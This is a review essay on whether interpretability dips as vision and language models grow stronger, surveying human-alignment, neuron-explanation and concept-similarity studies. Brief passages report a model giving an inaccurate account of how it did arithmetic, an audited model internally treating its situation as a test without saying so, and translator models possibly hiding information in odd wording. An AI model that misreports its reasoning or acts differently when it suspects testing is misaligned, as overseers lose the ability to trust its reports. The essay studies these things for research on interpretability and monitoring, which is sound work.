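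Scores also rose and then fell as networks were made wider or trained for longer. ResNet-50 reached its best score, 69.7, within the first few passes over the data and had dropped to 68.2 by the end of training. The highest scores came from networks with an accuracy of 20–40%, far below human level, although the images were only 64 pixels across, which lowers accuracy. Kumar and colleagues checked whether better classifiers are less sensitive to distortions, rely more on fine detail, or have their best features in a layer that the measure underweights. None of these explained the decline.

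This may have little to do with concepts, because someone can judge which of two patches is blurrier without knowing whether the photograph shows a dog or a sofa. A test of concepts has to include questions about the things in the picture.

### Which object is the odd one out

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) used a test of this kind in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*. People had picked the odd one out from three pictures of objects, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra. The dataset contains 1.46 million of these answers and covers 1,854 kinds of object. To get a network's answer, the researchers paired the two pictures with the most similar representations and counted the third as its choice. Guessing would match people's answers a third of the time, and the best possible score is about 67% because many triplets have no obvious answer.

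This time, agreement with people did not rise and then fall as networks' ImageNet accuracy increased. The correlation between the two was 0.099. Agreement depended on the training objective and the data, but not on the number of parameters. After the researchers fitted a linear adjustment to some of the human answers, models trained on captioned images or on an enormous labelled collection agreed with people about 60–61.5% of the time on new objects, more than those trained on ImageNet alone. But training on 6.6 billion captioned images gave about the same result as training on 400 million, so adding more images seemed to have stopped helping. Networks grouped animals and food much as people do, but did badly with sports equipment and royal objects.

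More recent models have given partly different results. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) gave a similar test to 45 models, including 23 closed commercial ones that answer in words. Ten of the 23 agreed with people more often than the best of 15 image encoders, the networks that turn a picture into activations. GPT-5-Nano, the smallest closed model, also beat every encoder, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Seven open models that combine an encoder with a language model did no better than guessing. Encoders like theirs did much better when tested directly, so the open models probably had the information but failed to use it in their answers. Anyone who plotted these scores against model size could mistake that failure for a stage of confused abstractions.

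Athreya and Malladi also compared mistakes. They showed the models 80 black silhouettes of objects that ten people had already tried to name. To see whether a model errs on the same pictures as people, they calculated

κ = (actual agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where "agreement" means that both are right or both are wrong. Suppose that a model is right on 90% of the silhouettes and people on 75%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 67.5% and both wrong on 2.5%, so they would agree on 70%. If they actually agree on 79%, κ is 0.09/0.30, or 0.3.

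Of the 45 models, 34 named the silhouettes more accurately than the people did. Only four of those 34 shared people's mistakes as much as people share one another's, and Claude Opus 4.6 shared them most. All four were closed models, but others with about the same accuracy shared people's mistakes much less. The exact ranking is unreliable because the test used only 80 pictures and ten observers.

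Even within one study, the effect of model size can depend on what people are judging. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) tested 25 image generators on pictures that violate the rules of natural scenes. Larger generators were closer to people in their judgments of cast shadows (the correlation between size and closeness was 0.65) and the direction of light (0.61), but not of reflections on surfaces (−0.26). Larger encoders weren't reliably closer to people.

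### Texture and shape

The best-known difference between image networks and people is texture bias. If a picture has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, most people see a cat, while many networks classify it as an elephant. Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced this test in 2019. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), a standard network such as ResNet-50 classifies by texture 70–80% of the time.

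An elephant detector that relies on wrinkled grey skin is an example of a confused concept. It works on most photographs because the skin is nearly always visible, but it misses elephants in silhouettes and line drawings and mistakes a wrinkled grey sofa for an elephant. If Olah is right, stronger models should drop the shortcut.

Many models now rely at least somewhat less on texture, but not simply because they are bigger. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite earlier work in which altered training images or larger datasets reduced this reliance. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still finds a strong texture preference in standard encoders, and a marked shift towards shape when language guides the training. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports shape-based vision from training that imitates how human sight develops,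 using no more than 1.5 million images. The silhouette results also show that most current models can recognise objects by shape when there is no texture, but not which of the two a model prefers when they conflict.

The usual score makes that question harder to answer than it should be. Shape bias is

(answers matching the shape) / (answers matching the shape or the texture)

so it ignores every answer that matches neither. A model that names the shape in 600 of 1,000 pictures and the texture in 300 has a shape bias of 67%. So does a model that names the shape in 100 and the texture in 50, and gets the other 850 completely wrong.

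The pictures have problems too. The texture usually fills the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams* found that removing it from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as special training against texture bias did. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) adds that the supposed textures often contain recognisable outlines, so a model that picks the "texture" answer may have been responding to a shape.

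### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network misclassify it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that the alterations often change patterns that help to predict what is in a photograph but that people can't see or don't use. If so, misclassifying such an image may not mean that the network lacks a proper concept of the object.

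In one experiment, researchers altered pictures of, say, dogs until a network classified them as cats, then labelled them "cat" and trained a new network on such images. To a person, the labels looked wrong throughout. Yet the new network did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It could only have learned this from the invisible alterations, so these must have contained something that real cats have too.

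Such features are hard to place on Olah's curve. They look alien because they are useful and people don't have them, but an alien concept should also work in new cases, and these fail when someone tampers with a few pixels. Whether that counts against them depends on which new cases seem like fair tests. A pattern that identifies cats in every unaltered photograph is accurate on those photographs, but a similar pattern would be too unreliable for a car to use to detect pedestrians.

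If invisible patterns make networks hard to understand, networks trained to resist tampering should be easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found some support for this in 2023. When participants worked from synthetic images, generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible, a tamper-resistant ResNet-50 scored significantly higher than every other network except GoogLeNet. But real photographs helped far more, and with them few networks differed significantly. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) cites evidence that tamper-resistant networks may still use features unlike ours unless their training specifically encourages a match.

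### A U-shape with a different horizontal axis

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) predicted that models that resemble people either closely or hardly at all would learn new categories from fewer examples than models in between. At first sight, this result looks very much like a valley.

Their argument treats teaching as communication over a noisy line. A teacher knows a new object that a student has never seen, and describes it by answering questions such as "Is it more like a shark than like a dolphin?" Each answer is one bit. If the student arranges objects differently from the teacher, some answers will be wrong from the student's point of view. Let e be the share of such questions on which the two disagree. Information theory gives the useful content of each answer as

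C = 1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

and the student needs at least 1/C times as many answers as a student who agrees with the teacher about everything.

| Disagreement e | Useful bits per answer | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1× |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.9× |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 8.4× |
| 0.5 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 8.4× |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 1.9× |

The table is symmetrical because a student who knows that 90% of the answers are wrong can reverse them all and be right 90% of the time. The calculation assumes that disagreements are random, but a real model's disagreements with people are more systematic. If it groups dolphins with sharks, it will do so every time, and repeating the lesson won't average out the error.

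To test the prediction, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. They also measured how well each model learned 100 new categories from 1 to 80 examples of each. The most human-like models learned best, but the least human-like ones beat those in the middle. A similar pattern appeared on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that most classifiers get wrong. By one measure of resemblance to human judgments, the five most human-like models averaged 60% accuracy on this set, the five closest to average resemblance 10%, and the five least human-like 31%.

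This U plots performance against representational alignment, whereas Olah's curve has model strength on the horizontal axis. Swapping the axes doesn't turn one curve into the other. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also found a weak U when they plotted ImageNet accuracy against representational alignment. The more accurate models tended to be either very like people or very unlike them, with less accurate models in between. This doesn't mean that models become less human-like as they improve and then more human-like again.

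The theory can't explain the left-hand side of the U either, at least for any model that agrees with people more often than chance. Under the formula, models that agree with people on 55%, 65% and 75% of these questions need about 138, 15 and 5 times as much data as a perfectly matched student, so learning gets steadily easier as agreement rises. The left-hand side appears only below 50%, where a model would have to disagree with people on most questions, for example by judging a cat to be more like a candelabra than like a dog. It would be surprising if ordinary trained classifiers did that. The statistical test didn't check whether any did, because it measured each model's distance from the average model instead of from 50%.

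Something else probably produces the left-hand arm. Sucholutsky and Griffiths mention that all the BEiT models, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images, had very low representational alignment but learned new categories well. Four of the 491 models are BEiT models, so they could make up most of the "least human-like five". Athreya and Malladi also found that BEiT and another model trained by filling in gaps shared people's mistakes on silhouettes less than any other encoder. This training method may simply give models good features that are organised differently from people's. The strong result for the most human-like models fits the theory much better.

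### The measured shapes and Olah's curve

ImageNet is a fair test of the right-hand half of the curve because, as Muttenthaler and colleagues note, the best models already outperformed the best individual people on it by some measures in 2022.

| Measurement | Horizontal axis | Shape found | Shape Olah's idea implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting units in 835 networks | Accuracy, about 60–90% | Falls | Rises until near human level |
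| Predicting units in one ResNet-50 | Training time | Jumps, then falls slowly | Falls, then rises |
| Clarity of neurons in convolutional networks | Size and accuracy | Mostly rises | Rises after the valley |
| Judging distorted patches | Accuracy | Peaks at 20–40%, then falls | Peaks near human level |
| Choosing the odd one out (2022) | Accuracy | Flat | Peaks near human level |

A defender of the curve could say that the long decline after GoogLeNet is the first descent into the valley. But Olah placed GoogLeNet on the way up, so his original observation would be wrong. Models close to human accuracy should also have started to recover by now. The decline could instead be the final descent towards alien concepts, but then the peak would come well short of human level, and Hubinger would lose much of the reassurance he drew from the curve.

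These studies can't distinguish alien concepts from confused ones, because participants saw only a handful of example images and had no chance to study a feature at length. A grandmaster given the same few minutes with AlphaZero's chess concepts might also have found them meaningless.

Weaker networks have had much less attention. Kumar and colleagues tested very weak ones and found that resemblance to people rose from the start with no dip, but they only measured how networks judge distorted patches. The 835 networks all have reasonably good ImageNet accuracy, so the valley would lie at lower accuracies than theirs. The obvious experiment is to train networks ranging from a linear model to GoogLeNet on the same photographs and ask people to predict what their units do, but nobody has yet run it.

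## What the insides of language models show

In the exchange behind *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Neel Nanda began his case for doubting the valley by arguing that a one-layer transformer is easier to interpret than a large one, whereas tiny image models are very hard to interpret. Olah's digit recogniser, for example, had become hard to understand as soon as it gained a hidden layer. A curve based on image models might therefore be the wrong shape for language models.

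The questioner saw no conflict, because one-layer transformers could be the simple models at the left end of the curve, GPT-2 (a 2019 model from OpenAI) could be near the bottom of the valley, and the larger models of 2022 might not have climbed out yet. A commenter placed the simple end even earlier, at a sparse bag-of-words model, which uses only which words a text contains and ignores their order. A spam filter that adds points for "winner" and "prize" works this way. On that reading, a one-layer transformer is already partway down into the valley, and every later model is deeper. Another reader doubted that GPT-style models would ever get out, because predicting internet text is such an odd way to learn about the world.

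Others replied that tidy algorithms may be better suited to text than to pixels, or that Olah's curve might reappear if the vertical axis showed total explained capability. Nobody in the discussion offered measurements.

Whether even one-layer transformers are easy to understand depends on which part a researcher examines. These models have attention, which moves information between words, and usually neurons, which process the information at each word. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire recalls that when Anthropic in 2023 graded how interpretable the neurons of a small one-layer model were, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did. So if one-layer transformers are easy to understand, the reason isn't that people could read their neurons one at a time,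 at least with the tools of 2023.

### Cheese and fromage

The questioner also suggested that GPT-2 might be too small to capture that "cheese" and "fromage" mean essentially the same thing, while a larger model might represent both with one concept.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for shared concepts of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's neurons using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They traced how these features influence one another and the answer, then checked their account by changing activations in the original model.

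Researchers asked a language model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness, while separate features represented the language and determined the output word. Of the 27 features in the groups that seemed multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. The researchers then replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym for "small" in whichever language it was answering. When they replaced the smallness features with features for heat, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.

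To see how general this is, they ran the model on paragraphs about many subjects, along with translations, and calculated

overlap = (features active in both versions) / (features active in either version)

If an English paragraph and its French translation each activate 100 features and have 40 in common, the overlap is 40 of 160 distinct features, or 25%. The baseline is the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

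The first and last layers were highly specific to each language, while the middle layers shared much more across languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and either English or French. Anthropic reports that shared circuitry increases with model scale. The result for Chinese is more impressive because a model can't match English and Chinese words by spelling, as it could with "fruit" in English and French.

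Larger models probably merge more of their concepts across languages, but the comparison between sizes is the weakest part of the evidence. It covers only two models, and each needs its own transcoder, the tool used to break its computation into features. A transcoder with few features might use one for cheese in any language, while a larger transcoder might add separate features for "cheese" on an English menu and "fromage" on a French one. The measured overlap between languages could therefore differ between the two models even if they represented concepts in the same way.

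The experiments that changed activations are more trustworthy, because a quirk of the transcoder is unlikely to make the real model produce the right French word. The researchers did push the synonym features to six times their normal strength, though about four times was enough to change the answer in all three languages. But they ran these experiments only on the larger model, so the results don't show that the smaller one lacked shared concepts. The experiments are also among the method's successes, and it gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

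Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own models on different mixtures of languages and also found highly similar features across languages, with language-specific steps that turn them into words. This makes it unlikely that shared concepts are peculiar to Claude, but they could still be an artefact of the method, because the study used the same kind of transcoder.

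A model that has merged "cheese" and "fromage" into one concept could still count tofu as cheese in both languages. A crisp concept has to cover every form of the thing and nothing else. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an Anthropic study that tested both requirements for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. It might respond weakly to similar bridges, but it activated most strongly only for the Golden Gate. When researchers set the feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model generated text claiming to be the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz argue that features like this coexist with cruder mechanisms, so one model may have both crisp and confused concepts.

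### Rough rules that give exact answers

Arithmetic shows how hard it can be to tell confused abstractions from human-level understanding. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 along two paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other looks up the last digit of the sum, which is 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. The estimate can be off by up to 4 and still lead to the correct answer, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart.

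The estimate is a rough rule of the kind Olah expected in the valley. But here the two rules complement each other instead of conflicting, and the lookup works in unfamiliar settings. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements and in academic references. In one reference, the model had to predict the year volume 36 of a journal appeared. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A mixture of heuristics therefore shows that a concept is confused only if the mixture also fails in some cases.

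When asked how it had found the sum, the model described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. A researcher who believed this would have wrongly concluded that the model had used that familiar method.

### Automatic explanations of neurons

Case studies like these cover only a few prompts. Comparing whole models requires scoring explanations for thousands of neurons, so language models are used both to write the explanations and to test them. Researchers give one model text that activates a neuron, and it writes an explanation of what the neuron responds to. Another model uses the explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text, and the explanation scores well if the predictions are accurate.

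In 2023, OpenAI's project on automatic explanations, which Cammarata started, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He has since studied Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. He now estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron "poles" (the positive or negative sign of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

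The models, the tools and the definition of a clear neuron have all changed since 2023, so the fiftyfold difference doesn't show that models have become fifty times clearer. Cammarata attributes much of the gap to the early tools. For example, a neuron that responds to the Titanic also seemed to respond to unrelated text. It was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to appear, which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

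*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) makes a similar point by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes to answers about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both. An automatic description of what activates the neuron didn't mention John. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

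A neuron can have a clear function without representing a clear concept. One neuron is well described as making "John" more likely, but we learn very little from that description about what the model has learned about the Gospels. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. Each neuron could be easy to describe even if the concept they form together is still hard to find, or still confused.

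Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested descriptions of neurons in a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A judge model given a neuron's description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this test easy, because a description that is too broad can still pass. Someone who thinks a neuron detects cheese, when it detects only Camembert, will still do well if the alternative is a passage about tax law.

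In their other, harder test, they switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced the neuron's activity with activity predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The figure applies only when the neuron is strongly active, and people in the vision studies also did best with the most extreme images. But strong activations seem to matter most. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, the model's error rose by only 2.9%.

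All of these scores come from tools that can find patterns where there are none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which standard methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the huge number of comparisons. A study of model size should therefore include a random network of each size, especially because a larger network gives the tool more chances to find a coincidence.

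The choice of text also matters, because a description that predicts a neuron's activity well on ordinary web pages may fail in situations unlike the model's training. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers took up interpretability partly to explain what models do in such situations.

### More neurons for each prediction

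The Qwen figures can't show how interpretability changes with size, because each comes from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study measured how many neurons each model must keep active on each token to keep its error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

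The limit is a little stricter for large models, because their error is lower to begin with and 2.9% of it is a smaller amount. This may exaggerate the rise in the number of neurons. The study also didn't check whether anyone can understand the remaining neurons. But it suggests how Nanda and Cammarata could both be right. Single neurons may be as clear in a large model as in a small one, while each prediction becomes harder to explain because it involves many more of them. Interpretability would then fall as models grow, even if they had no confused concepts.

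Cammarata's work on image models challenges the idea of a valley more directly. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy for him to interpret. After he improved the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, 99–100% of them were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and all were broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had separate neurons for more specific kinds.

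If Cammarata is right, a network with too few neurons draws fewer distinctions but doesn't use the tangle of bad rules that Olah expected, so its concept of a car is coarse rather than confused. His work is close to the experiment that the vision studies lacked, though it doesn't extend down to a linear model. He calls his view a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what he counts as one concept. His view also fits poorly with Dravid and colleagues' finding that the most selective neurons make up a smaller share of larger models.

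### When the clearest neurons are the worst ones

A network isn't necessarily more accurate when its easily explained neurons are active. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) described neurons with logical formulas, such as "water or river, but not blue". They scored each formula by how closely it matched the inputs that activated the neuron, and compared this score with how often the network was right when the neuron was active.

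In a network that recognises scenes in photographs, accuracy tended to be higher when the active neurons had higher explanation scores, with a correlation of 0.31. In a language network that judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, the correlation was −0.60, so the network tended to do worse when its most easily explained neurons were active. One neuron favoured "contradiction" when the first sentence mentioned a man and the second didn't, though the full formula also involved women, eating and dancing. That rule would wrongly favour "contradiction" if the first sentence were "A man is cooking with his daughter" and the second were "A child is cooking".

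This neuron reflects a confused concept of contradiction, yet it is easy to understand, like the rule that judged nesting depth by averaging brackets.

Mu and Andreas attribute the opposite results to the concepts their formulas could use. For photographs, the formulas could use 1,105 labelled scenes, objects, parts and colours, many of them useful for recognising a scene. For language, they could use individual words, parts of speech and the amount of overlap between the two sentences. No short formula in those terms can capture whether one sentence implies another, so a neuron that responded to a better concept would have scored badly. The network had learned crude rules, but the tool was also much better at finding crude rules than good ones.

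These correlations compare neurons within a single network, so they can't show what happens as networks get stronger. The language network was also far simpler than a modern transformer.

### Language models with human concepts built in

Developers can also supply the concepts themselves instead of searching for them after training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built models around a list of more than 33,000 concepts, which they compiled by tagging millions of documents and merging similar tags. The models learn to recognise these concepts in text. A layer just before the output then splits the score for each possible next word into a sum:

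score = part from listed concepts + part from unlisted concepts + remainder

If the model predicts "cheddar", for example, a user can see how much of the score came from a concept for cheese.

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without this layer, using amounts of computation that varied a thousandfold. Larger models detected the listed concepts more accurately, separated them better from unlisted ones and relied on them for more of each prediction. The layer made performance slightly worse, but this loss didn't grow with scale. Their main model, Steerling-8B, scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

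These results show no stage of confused abstractions, but the study's design would make one hard to detect. Training directly rewards the models for matching the list, and larger models usually get better at whatever training rewards. The list contains concepts people already have, so the study can't show whether a larger model would develop them on its own. Any alien concepts would have to be in the unlisted part or the remainder.

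Confused concepts could also exist earlier in the network. The sum shows how much "cheese" contributed to a prediction, but not how the earlier layers identified the text as being about cheese, which might have involved many rough rules. The study is better evidence for the practical claim that greater capability needn't make a language model less interpretable if its developers are willing to constrain it.

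### From full explanations to translations

Anthropic's interpretability team, which did the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, has since changed its priorities. The team used to aim for a full account of how a network works, by breaking it into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. It now concentrates more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). A complete account has proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving easier, and Anthropic already uses such tools for some of its monitoring, though the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

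A full account could be difficult because of superposition or the number of neurons behind each prediction, so the difficulty doesn't show that large models are in the valley. The tools are also incomplete. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, imitated the model's neurons imperfectly and used its attention patterns without explaining them. Some of Lindsey's reasons concern urgency rather than difficulty. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and Anthropic needs to investigate misbehaviour that has already happened.

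But the team's experience fits badly with the rising part of Olah's curve. By late 2026, models had matched or overtaken people at many tasks, so if the curve is right, full explanations should have been getting easier in those areas. This is only weak evidence against the curve, because nobody has compared domains where models are above human level with domains where they are still below it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a tool that translates a model's activations into text. The tool starts as two copies of the model under study. The first learns to describe an activation in words, and the second learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so a description that leaves out something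 important scores badly. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

The descriptions read as plausible English, but the underlying concepts may not be crisp. Training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and a fluent sentence about cheese could stand for one clean concept or for a collection of rough rules. The rebuilding step provides a partial check, because an alien concept with no name should be hard to convey in a paragraph of English, making the rebuilt activation less accurate. But the two copies train together, and they might learn to pass information through odd wording that means nothing to a human reader.

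Because the translators start as copies of the model, they also tend to become more capable as the model does. Hubinger, who co-wrote the work, suggested in 2019 that an overseer with help from AI might prevent the fall at the right-hand end of Olah's curve. If so, measured interpretability could rise with model strength because the interpreter had improved, even if the model's concepts were no clearer. To isolate the effect of the concepts, researchers would have to use equally capable interpreters to study weak and strong models.

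## Whether tuned language models group concepts as people do

Psychologists compare people's concepts by asking them which things are alike, and researchers can ask a chatbot the same questions. The answers show how closely its concepts resemble human ones, which most studies of language models' internals don't measure. If Olah's idea holds for language models, their groupings should become more like people's as they approach human ability and less like people's after they pass it. But tuning may also change how human a chatbot's groupings look, whatever its ability.

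### From answers to a map

In the triplet task, a person or a model decides which of two items is more like a third. For example, they might decide whether an owl is more like a crow or a lawnmower. One answer gives little information, but thousands can be combined into a map of the items. A computer can start with the items at random positions and move them until the distances between them reproduce as many answers as possible. Items that the person or model treats as similar then lie close together.

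Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, made maps of this kind for 77 open models. They tested each model on about 35,000 triplets drawn from 128 everyday objects, such as badgers and bathrobes. This was roughly a tenth of the possible triplets. The human map came from an earlier study in which 12,340 people picked the odd one out of three objects. That study used a different algorithm, but the two algorithms gave nearly identical maps when the researchers applied both to the same human answers.

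Each map has 30 dimensions, and only the distances in it mean anything. So the researchers rotated, shifted and resized each model's map to fit the human one as well as possible, then calculated

R² = 1 − (squared distances left between matching items) / (squared spread of the human map)

The best model, a tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.492, where 1 is a perfect match. It therefore still left about half of the human arrangement unexplained.

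### Tuning and size

Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of representational alignment. With other factors held equal, it went with an R² about 0.13 higher, and the effect was larger still (about 0.24) when the researchers repeated the study with 213 emotion words, such as "dread" and "love". These are some of the pairs in their ranking:

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 0.092 | 0.085 |
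| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.147 | 0.438 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.127 | 0.431 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.143 | 0.460 |
| Qwen2, 7B | 0.294 | 0.446 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.104 | 0.459 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.363 | 0.492 |
| Falcon, 7B | 0.175 | 0.103 |

The Gemma 3 models offer a nearly clean test of whether a valley of confused abstractions appears as models grow, and they show none. The tuned versions' scores rise sharply between 270 million and 4 billion parameters and then level off, while the base versions score poorly at every size.

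Across all 77 models, size on its own had a correlation of 0.45 with R², but it added nothing once the statistical model included the other factors. This is weaker evidence against Olah's capacity explanation than it sounds, because two of those factors measured layer width, and both still predicted a better match. A transformer's parameter count depends mostly on its width and depth, so adding size to a statistical model that already includes width provides little new information.

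A few developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of tuning. Average R² was 0.269 for the base models, 0.333 after supervised training on good answers, 0.372 after training on people's or models' preferences between answers, and 0.360 after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. But the figures for one of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B, seem to be mislabelled. The score listed for its base version matches the full ranking's score for Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI had already tuned, and the score listed after reinforcement learning belongs to Meta's own chatbot. In the other three models, supervised and preference training each raised R². Only two of them had reinforcement learning, which barely changed R² in the larger one (0.406 to 0.414) and lowered it sharply in the smaller one (0.357 to 0.241).

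### Changed concepts or better answers

A base model treats a question as text to continue, so it may answer badly about owls and crows even if its concepts of them are fine. Some of Studdiford and colleagues' results fit this explanation. R² for the base version of Qwen's 7B model fell from 0.294 to 0.104 between one generation and the next, and it seems unlikely that the newer model understood household objects much less well. R² also correlated at 0.68 with scores on an instruction-following test.

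To separate the two possibilities, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, compared the answers of 32 small and medium-sized models with what their activations imply. They used 2,539 word triplets, each judged by at least 17 people. To measure the activations, they gave the model one word at a time and checked which of the two options had activations closer to those of the third word. To get the answers, they asked the tuned models directly. The table shows how often each model matched the majority of people. Guessing would score 0.50, and individual people scored 0.82.

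| Model | Internal, base | Internal, tuned | Spoken, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenELM, 450M | 0.82 | 0.81 | No valid answers |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Model size greatly affected the models' answers but hardly affected their internal similarities. The internal scores are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer matched people best. Even so, a model with 450 million parameters arranged words about as people do and could not answer a single question about them.

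Internal scores rose after tuning by 11 to 14 points in the Qwen2.5 models and by 19 in Nvidia's Minitron 4B, but hardly at all in Llama. Linhardt and colleagues conclude that tuning changed the Qwen and Minitron representations. That may be right, but the tuned models received each word inside a chat template, while the base models received it almost bare. Transformers often produce unusual activations for the first token of a text, and in a base model that uses no start marker, that token is part of the word being tested. Testing both versions with the same surrounding text would show how much of the gain comes from tuning.

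Language models can have fairly human concepts without any tuning. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave base models a definition, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the word. With 24 solved examples in the prompt, Llama 3 70B produced the exact word 89% of the time. The researchers then used the model's internal states after each definition to predict which of three objects people would call the odd one out. They were right 52.4% of the time, just over halfway from guessing (33.3%) to the limit set by disagreement among people (67.7%). Using the same states, they sorted objects into human categories, such as animals and food, with 91% accuracy.

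They also compared how different base models arranged concepts. Models that found the right word more than 70% of the time had similar arrangements, while those below 50% differed from the more accurate models and from one another. As with vision models, this may be because weak models are confused in different ways, but a model that merely fails to follow the examples would also have an odd arrangement.

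Training on human ratings also tests whether tuning changes a model's concepts. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of how strongly they experience things through each sense and through body movements. The correlation between the model's pattern of similarities and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72 on English words. It rose to 0.58 even when the training ratings were for Dutch words. But when the researchers presented the training material as questions and answers, the model's ratings of individual words got almost no closer to people's.

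Wu and colleagues describe the improvement as a reorganisation of the model's representations, but they measured only its ratings. A deeper change in the concept of a flower should show up whatever the format of the training. If the model had instead learned how people use a rating scale, that would explain why the improvement transferred between languages but not between formats.

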